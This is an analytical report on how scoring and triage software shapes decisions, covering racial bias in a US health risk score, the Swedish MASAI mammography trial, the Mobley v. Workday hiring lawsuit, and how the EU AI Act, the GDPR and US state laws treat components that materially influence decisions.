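The guarantee holds only while new requests resemble the ones used for calibration and the models stay the same. OpenAI replaced the default model for ChatGPT's free users five times between November 2025 and August 2026. A router calibrated by this method would have needed a new set of labelled requests each time.

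## Triage scores in health care

Hospitals use scores to help decide which patients get doctors' scarce attention, much as a router sends some requests to the expensive model. A US score used to select patients for extra care left out many sick Black patients. In Sweden, using a score to triage mammograms nearly halved radiologists' reading workload, with no sign that they missed more cancers.

### Two thresholds for extra care

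Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified the patient for the programme. For scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's doctor received information from the patient's records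 and a prompt to consider enrolment. Patients below the 55th percentile received neither automatic identification nor a prompt to their doctor.

About 3% of patients scored above the upper threshold and were automatically identified for the programme, but it enrolled only 1.3% of the sample. Doctors' judgement and administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, determined who got a place.

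### Equal costs, unequal illness

The software was meant to predict health needs, but its target variable (the quantity a model learns to predict) was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year. This was a reasonable choice because insurers already record costs, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

A score R is calibrated between two groups for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome:

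E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This was nearly true when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients' later care cost $5,147 and White patients' cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only cost would have found almost no bias.

The equation does not hold when Y is illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

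Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, discrimination, and distrust of doctors.

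Suppose two patients have the same four conditions. One sees specialists and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $10,200 (both figures are invented). A perfect predictor of cost would rank the second patient lower. Hiding patients' race from the software would not help, and the software never used race anyway.

Comparing how often the software flagged each group wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the upper threshold, so the software might even have seemed to favour them. But they were much sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2, so an accurate measure of need would have flagged even more of them.

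The researchers simulated a score without the gap in health to estimate how many more Black patients it would flag. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

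That figure is a better measure of the bias than of what new software could achieve. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, and it replaced White patients with Black patients but never the reverse.

### Choosing another target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, again without race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

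| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. These patients had almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by the model trained on total costs, so a health system that wants to prevent hospital stays would lose little by switching.

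The programme needs an estimate of how much each patient would benefit from a place, and none of the three targets quite measures that. Using costs or illness assumes that patients with the greatest needs benefit most. But someone with five well-controlled conditions might gain less from a nurse's help than someone with one dangerous condition and no regular doctor. A health system could test the assumption by offering places at random to some eligible patients and comparing their later health with that of the rest.

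### What doctors did with the scores

Doctors could have corrected much of the bias because they knew their patients and could see their records. To find out whether they did, the researchers compared actual enrolment with enrolment under four simulated rules that filled the same number of places.

| Enrolment rule | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
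| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The Black share of enrolled patients was only 0.9 percentage points higher than it would have been under random selection, and the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper, doctors corrected "a small part" of the bias, but the data are also consistent with no correction. The enrolled patients did not have more chronic conditions than randomly selected patients with similar scores would have had.

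This doesn't prove the doctors chose badly, since they may have looked for patients likely to take part, and the simulations ignore the administrative rules. The prompts may also have been too common to get much attention, as they covered about 42% of patients for a programme that enrolled 1.3%. Whatever the reason, having a person make the final decision did little to change whom the score favoured.

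### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

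The manufacturer's test shows that the bias extended beyond one hospital and that a new target could remove most of it. But the test measured only scores, so it doesn't show that more Black patients who were sick got places or that their health improved. In 2019 the two sides planned to include better measures of health in a later version of the software.

The problem went beyond one manufacturer. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs. A developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison, because the patients such a model flags account for a smaller share of total costs. Buyers who rely on such rankings give developers a reason to keep predicting costs, even though that target is biased.

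### One radiologist or two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, because each may miss cancers the other would catch. Most scans are normal and breast radiologists are scarce, so the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could show which scans needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Scans that the software failed to score got the standard double reading.

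The software also helped the radiologists find cancers. They could see every score. For scans scoring 8 or more, they could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them.

The table includes the later results for interval cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years.

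| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

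The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and its cancer detection rate was 29% higher (95% interval 9% to 51%). Both groups had almost the same number of false alarms.

Transpara was trained to find cancer, a target much closer to the purpose of screening than medical cost was to health need. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, using biopsy results to confirm over 10,000 cancers. They also marked places on earlier scans where a cancer had been visible but radiologists had missed it. A model trained only to imitate radiologists' past decisions would have learned to miss those cancers too. Cancers that nobody ever found still couldn't be labeled, because there were no biopsies to confirm them.

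### What happened to low-scored scans

In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two examined each low-scoring scan and could still recall the woman. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported an earlier safety analysis of about 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The table shows where radiologists found the 244 cancers in that group.

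| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

A second reader would have found few more cancers among the low-scored scans. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which is about 9% more at the detection rates in this trial. If the same percentage applied to scans scoring 1 to 9, a second reader would have added about three cancers to the 36 found there. Screening detected 41 more cancers in the whole AI group than in the control group.

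Women could also get further tests for reasons unrelated to the score. Of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. Patients with low scores from the US software had no comparable second chance, because it didn't prompt anyone to look at them.

The radiologists often disagreed with the software. They had instructions to recall women whose scans it flagged as extra high risk, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but in the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of these women. In the safety analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women in this category, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have raised the AI group's total recalls by about a third.

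The radiologists' discretion differs from that of the US doctors in ways that probably matter. Radiologists examined the evidence for every patient and learned from follow-up tests whether the women they recalled had cancer, whereas a doctor who declines to enrol a patient in a care programme may never find out whether it would have helped. But Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety might itself lead radiologists to rely too much on the software.

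### Cancers found between screenings

The table of low-scored scans can't show cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. Many of these eventually appear as interval cancers, which is why the trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate.

The researchers decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met this criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers (P = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI in the trial (82, compared with 93 without it), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

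The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

standard reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra detections. Some of these may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and finding them sooner means treatment can start earlier. Others may be growths that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping patients.

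The types of cancer are mostly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded surrounding tissue. The lowest-grade ductal type, which is the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. If AI-supported reading mainly finds cancers earlier, the women in that group should have fewer cancers, or at least fewer advanced ones, at their next screening.

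MASAI compared two complete ways of reading scans, so it doesn't isolate the effect of triage. Removing a reader is unlikely by itself to increase the number of cancers found. The marks and visible scores probably account for much of the gain, by drawing attention to areas that radiologists would have missed. To separate the effects, researchers could have two radiologists read every scan with the marks in one group, and use the score only to decide how many radiologists read each scan in another. A hospital that bought the triage function without the marks might not get the same results.

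The trial also used one version of one AI system, with one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Their results could differ as the software changes, and only continued monitoring of interval cancers would show whether it is still safe for just one radiologist to read low-scored scans.

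### Triage in an emergency department

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency, and the order can determine how long a very sick person waits. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomly assigned 18,000 adults to three equal groups. Staff sorted one group with an AI-supported system and the other two with established methods, one with the Emergency Severity Index and one with the Manchester Triage System.

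The AI group had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than the Manchester group (95% interval 53% to 68%). Complications occurred in 4.4% of the AI group and 10.3% of the Manchester group. If triage alone caused these differences, changing the triage method would be one of the most effective changes a hospital could make.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. If the interval comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, it implies about 380 deaths in the Manchester group and 155 in the AI group. A death rate of 6% would be very high for adults arriving at an emergency department. Triage also affects survival mainly by changing how soon patients get care and from whom, so sorting the same patients differently would have to have prevented more than half of the deaths in the Manchester group.

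The design could also exaggerate the benefit. Patients in all three groups presumably shared the same doctors and beds, so moving a patient in the AI group up the queue could make someone in another group wait longer. The comparison would then count both the benefit to one patient and the harm to the other in favour of the AI system. Assigning each day to a single triage system would largely avoid this. A study at several hospitals should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

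### Outcomes for different groups

A triage model can improve average outcomes and still serve some patients badly. *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes how this could happen when software sorts patients by the symptoms they report. If developers calibrated the software mainly on younger patients, White patients or speakers of the majority language, it may underestimate the urgency of symptoms that other patients describe differently. Someone having a heart attack who reports tiredness and a heavy feeling might then get a routine appointment. Changing the target variable would not necessarily fix this, because the error comes from how the model interprets the patient's description.

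MASAI only partly rules out such differences. Gommers and colleagues found that AI-supported reading had higher sensitivity across age groups and levels of breast density. But Swedish clinics do not routinely record race or ethnicity, so the trial could not compare results by either, even though up to 35% of the women it targeted had an immigrant background.

The US study had the opposite gap. It compared Black and White patients in detail, but it did not follow similar patients with and without a place in the programme. It shows who was sicker at the same score, but not how much their health worsened because the software did not select them.

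## Screening of job applicants

Employers, like hospitals, use software to help decide which cases get a person's attention. Workday, a US company, is one of the largest suppliers. Its recruiting software received more than 356 million job applications in 2024, according to testimony reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, is testing whether a software company can be liable for discrimination when its customers do the hiring. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

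### From application to recruiter

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature parses the job posting and the application into data that software can compare, extracts the skills in each, and works out how well they match. The employer sees a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that there is no score yet.

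Another feature, Spotlight, grades applications from A to D by how closely the applicant's qualifications fit the job. A third, Fetch, finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Employers choose which features to switch on.

Suppose 300 people apply for a job and 40 of them get an A. A recruiter who sorts the list by grade and needs ten people to interview may never open the other 260 applications. Those applicants would then have no chance of an interview, even though nobody decided to reject them.

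The scores that screening software gives applicants can put a group at a disadvantage even if the software never receives anyone's age, race or health. A graduation year indicates age, the name of a college can suggest race, and a gap between jobs may be due to illness.

It is disputed whether the software also rejects applicants by itself. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", which suggests that it can, but the company maintains that its AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer.

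### The vendor as an agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and had been turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

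US discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on Mobley's allegation that employers had delegated part of their traditional role to the software, namely rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

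Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and then drops everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the program only carries out the employer's rule. Workday's software allegedly goes further by using AI to recommend some candidates over others.

She also considered a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they could not have intended to discriminate. Unless the vendor counted as an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

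Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself and did not show that Workday recruited candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining federal claims alleged disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. At this stage, judges have to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the software did.

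### The "unified policy"

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed this was the first in the United States over age discrimination by AI in hiring.

Workday had argued that the applicants' situations were too different for a joint case. Employers can switch the AI features on or off and use or ignore the results, and the applicants had different qualifications and applied for different jobs. Lin replied that the AI recommendation system was itself a "unified policy". The court can decide for all the applicants together whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

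The injury she recognised is the loss of an equal chance to compete. Applicants can therefore seek a change in the software without showing that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could affect any claim for money.

A person belongs to the collective if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection. A recruiter need not have looked at the result. If a recruiter ignored a low score and read every application, the score's component effect on the applicant's outcome would be zero, but the applicant would still belong to the collective because the court's test concerns the conditions under which people competed.

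Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's report, criticises the court for giving more weight to the plaintiff's claims about the products than to Workday's evidence. That describes the ruling fairly, but preliminary certification is the first of two stages and only allows notices to go out. Lin declined to demand more proof at this stage partly because doing so could reward companies for withholding evidence. The defendant can later ask the court to break up the collective based on a fuller record, as Workday has now done.

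### The case in 2026

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that these applicants' claims could proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday could be liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable too.

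Lin also allowed a disability claim to continue. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's race claim and an allegation about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed to get permission to immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

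Workday denies the allegations. It told the trade publication HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that they consider only job qualifications, and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the applications of the overwhelming majority of those people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

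There is little public evidence of how screening software treats different groups of applicants. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated it and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports the results of one audit, by the consultancy Secretariat, which found no evidence of disparate impact in the grades Spotlight gave to people applying for jobs at Workday. The audit covered applications from September 2025 to February 2026 for the five most popular types of job in the New York City area. The description of the audit mentions data on gender and race but not on age or disability. Workday cautions that results may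 differ at other employers.

### People who follow biased recommendations

A biased screener would do less damage if recruiters corrected its recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 528 participants, recruited online, completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each task, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified and included to disguise the purpose of the study.

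All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships, such as a role in an Asian student association, indicated their race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias:

| Recommendations | Candidates the simulated AI favoured |
|---|---|
| None | No recommendations |
| Neutral | One White and one non-White candidate |
| Moderate bias | One group in 61–84% of cases |
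| Severe bias | One group every time |

The moderate rates were based on how often real embedding models preferred White candidates when matching résumés to job descriptions. Another version reversed the rates to favour non-White candidates.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they saw no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants shifted towards the group the AI favoured, and when the bias was severe, they preferred that group up to about 90% of the time.

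The 90% refers to the main measure, which was how often one group got more than half of the places, not to that group's share of the people chosen. Participants had to fill three places from two equal pairs, one from each group, and an unqualified candidate. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. If participants always avoided the unqualified candidate and favoured neither group, each of the other four would have a 75% chance of an interview. Favouring one group 90% of the time would raise its members' chances to 95% and lower the other group's to 55%.

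Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test before choosing made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against common stereotypes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is broader than what the researchers measured.

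Participants' opinions of the recommendations also affected how closely they followed them, but the recommendations sometimes swayed even those who thought them poor or unimportant. Hiring experience made no clear difference, which is some reason to expect recruiters to behave similarly. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the participants had no real vacancy to fill.

A recommendation also has unusual influence when candidates are equally qualified. Participants who followed the AI gave up nothing in quality, just as a shopping agent loses nothing by choosing the first of two identical products. Recruiters might resist more often if the AI passed over someone clearly better. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify an AI's bias or reduce it. Because recruiters rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done, they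 may be less willing to overrule software than the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial were.

Participants in the experiment also saw all five résumés. When a vacancy attracts hundreds of applications, the effect of a low grade depends on how far down the list recruiters read. An employer could measure this effect by hiding the grades for randomly chosen vacancies and comparing which applications its recruiters open with and without grades.

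### One screener at many employers

A biased recruiter affects applicants at one employer, and they can apply elsewhere. If the employers they apply to use the same screening software, a fault in it may count against an applicant at each one.

Suppose ten employers each screen out 50% of qualified younger applicants and 60% of qualified older ones (invented figures). The table compares employers that judge independently with employers that all rely on one shared score.

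| Applicants | Rejected by any one employer | Rejected by all ten, independent judgements | Rejected by all ten, shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Older | 60% | 0.6% | 60% |

An audit of any single employer would find the same gap of 10 percentage points whether employers judged applicants independently or used a shared score. But nearly everyone passes at least one screening when the judgements are independent, while a shared score means that most older applicants are rejected by every employer. Even if one of ten independent employers rejected all older applicants and the other nine treated them like younger ones, an older applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would be only 0.2%.

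Applicants pass the same number of screenings on average whether or not the employers share a score. With a shared score, though, the same people pass every screening, and they can usually take only one job. Passing ten screenings is worth little more to them than passing two or three, while everyone else gets no interview.

Real software is less extreme than this. Candidate Skills Match compares each applicant with a particular job posting, so someone with a low score for one job may have a high score for another. The employers still share the method, including any tendency to score a certain kind of career inaccurately. According to Workday, the three features at issue in the lawsuit also come from two developers, who trained them on different data.

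The number of employers using the software matters even more. Workday says that of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. At that rate, about two of the ten employers in the example would use the shared score. The chance that all ten would reject an applicant would be about 0.2% for younger applicants and 1% for older ones, far closer to the figures for independent judgements. If more employers switched the features on, the risk would rise steeply.

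This also affects how much Mobley's record proves. In her 2024 ruling, Lin called Workday the "common denominator" of his rejections and compared them to a single employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him. The plaintiffs say that employers using Workday made more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 for every 100 applications. If every application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time.

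But applicants differ, and chances vary greatly between jobs. Someone with a 2% chance of success per application would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. Mobley's applications also shared his résumé and work history, which different human recruiters might have judged the same way. His record of rejections made the claim plausible, which was all the ruling required, but it is not enough to separate the software's effect from these other explanations.

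Workday argues that its software can't be responsible because the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from employers that used the features as from those that didn't. This comparison is weak too. People join such a case because employers have turned them down, so they will report many rejections from both kinds of employer.

A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after those employers switched on the features, with a control group of employers that never used them. That requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the data the plaintiffs' expert received. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could often serve as a substitute.

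## The EU test of material influence on a decision

The plaintiffs in the Workday case sued after employers had used the company's software for years. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) requires suppliers to classify such software before putting it on the market. The classification depends partly on whether the software materially influences the outcome of decisions, so lawmakers and regulators have had to work out how to treat components that make no decision themselves.

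### The exemption and its four conditions

The Act's strictest rules for permitted AI apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems meant for listed uses in eight areas, among them employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. One listed use is filtering job applications. The supplier of a high-risk system, called the provider, must manage its risks, test it against measures set in advance and check its training data for bias.

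A system on the list is exempt from these duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This is the current wording, taken from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A system qualifies for the exemption if it meets any one of four conditions. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

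| Condition | Could be exempt | Would not meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents or labelling them "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
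| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The condition on past decisions allows the most influence. Software may point out that a completed decision departs from earlier ones, and an official may then change it, but only after properly reviewing the whole case.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for departures from a company's usual recruitment decisions. The software could meet the condition on past decisions, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, the exemption doesn't apply.

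Grading job applicants from A to D would presumably count as profiling too. Most systems that score people in the listed areas are therefore high-risk, no matter how little anyone relies on the scores. The influence test matters mainly for software that finds, sorts or prepares documents without evaluating the people they concern.

The exemption also applies only to systems on the list. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, can be classified as high-risk by a separate route that has no such exemption. That route would probably cover a mammogram scorer like the one in the Swedish trial.

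### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't release a draft until 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, there was no sign that it had done so. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

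Under the draft, a provider can't avoid high-risk status simply by requiring a person to make the final decision. Human involvement counts only if it helps show that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The US care programme and the hiring experiment support this position. In both, people made the final decision, but biased scores or recommendations still influenced whom they chose.

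Several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. Suppose one module turns CVs into structured data, another extracts skills, and a third ranks candidates by how well they match the vacancy. Parsing and extraction might look procedural on their own, but with the ranking they form a high-risk hiring system. The rule also covers AI agents that work together. It stops companies from splitting a product into parts that look harmless. It also makes technical sense, since Kim and colleagues could not predict the bias of a question-answering system from the bias of its embedding model and language model.

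A retriever inside a high-risk system shares that system's status. The European Commission would exempt a procedural tool linked to such a system only if the tool is genuinely separable and doesn't "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence a case. On a strict reading, even a text scanner would lose the exemption if a ranker used its output. The exemption is therefore most useful for tools whose output goes directly to people.

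The Commission is also strict about ranking and filtering. Software for a visa office can qualify for the exemption for procedural tasks if it scans files, converts them to text, sorts documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It doesn't qualify if it ranks documents by merit, hides any of them, labels some as more useful than others or suggests what to do next.

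Preparatory work can include indexing, searching and linking. The Commission gives the example of a tool that provides the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines to an official handling a benefits claim. The Commission treats these as general information, whereas an evaluation of the claim itself would play a decisive role in the decision.

### Registration and the 2027 start date

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to include a summary of why the system is exempt or a list of the member states where it is available. They still have to name the condition they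 rely on.

Someone checking the database can therefore learn that a company considers its tool preparatory, but not why. The lawmakers wanted to reduce costs and argued that authorities can still demand the full assessment, though researchers and rejected applicants cannot.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

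Systems already on the market by the new date will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Parliament and Council specify that further copies of an unchanged system count as already on the market. A provider could therefore sell an older, unchanged hiring tool to a private employer in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

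### When a credit score is itself a decision

EU data protection law already has a test that depends on how people use an output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

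In 2023, the Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

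The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender usually could not explain it.

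This test comes close to measuring a component effect, though the two can differ. If lenders refuse 95% of applicants with low scores, they may be following the score, or they may have seen low incomes and missed payments and would have refused anyway. To find out, someone would have to show lenders the same applications with different scores. The Court did not require such proof or set a threshold for "strongly".

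An AI system that produced the same score would be high-risk under the AI Act regardless of how lenders used it, because scoring people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and involves profiling. The GDPR test therefore matters more for automated scores outside that list. A provider whose system is exempt under the AI Act might still have duties under the GDPR.

### Colorado and California

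Colorado's law is more explicit about how a component can influence a decision without making it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, health care and public benefits. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone decides.

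Companies that make components for such systems also have duties, unless another company integrates the component without their knowledge. The law excludes administrative routing and customer service triage only where they don't materially influence access to a service or opportunity. It excludes search, product recommendations and content moderation entirely.

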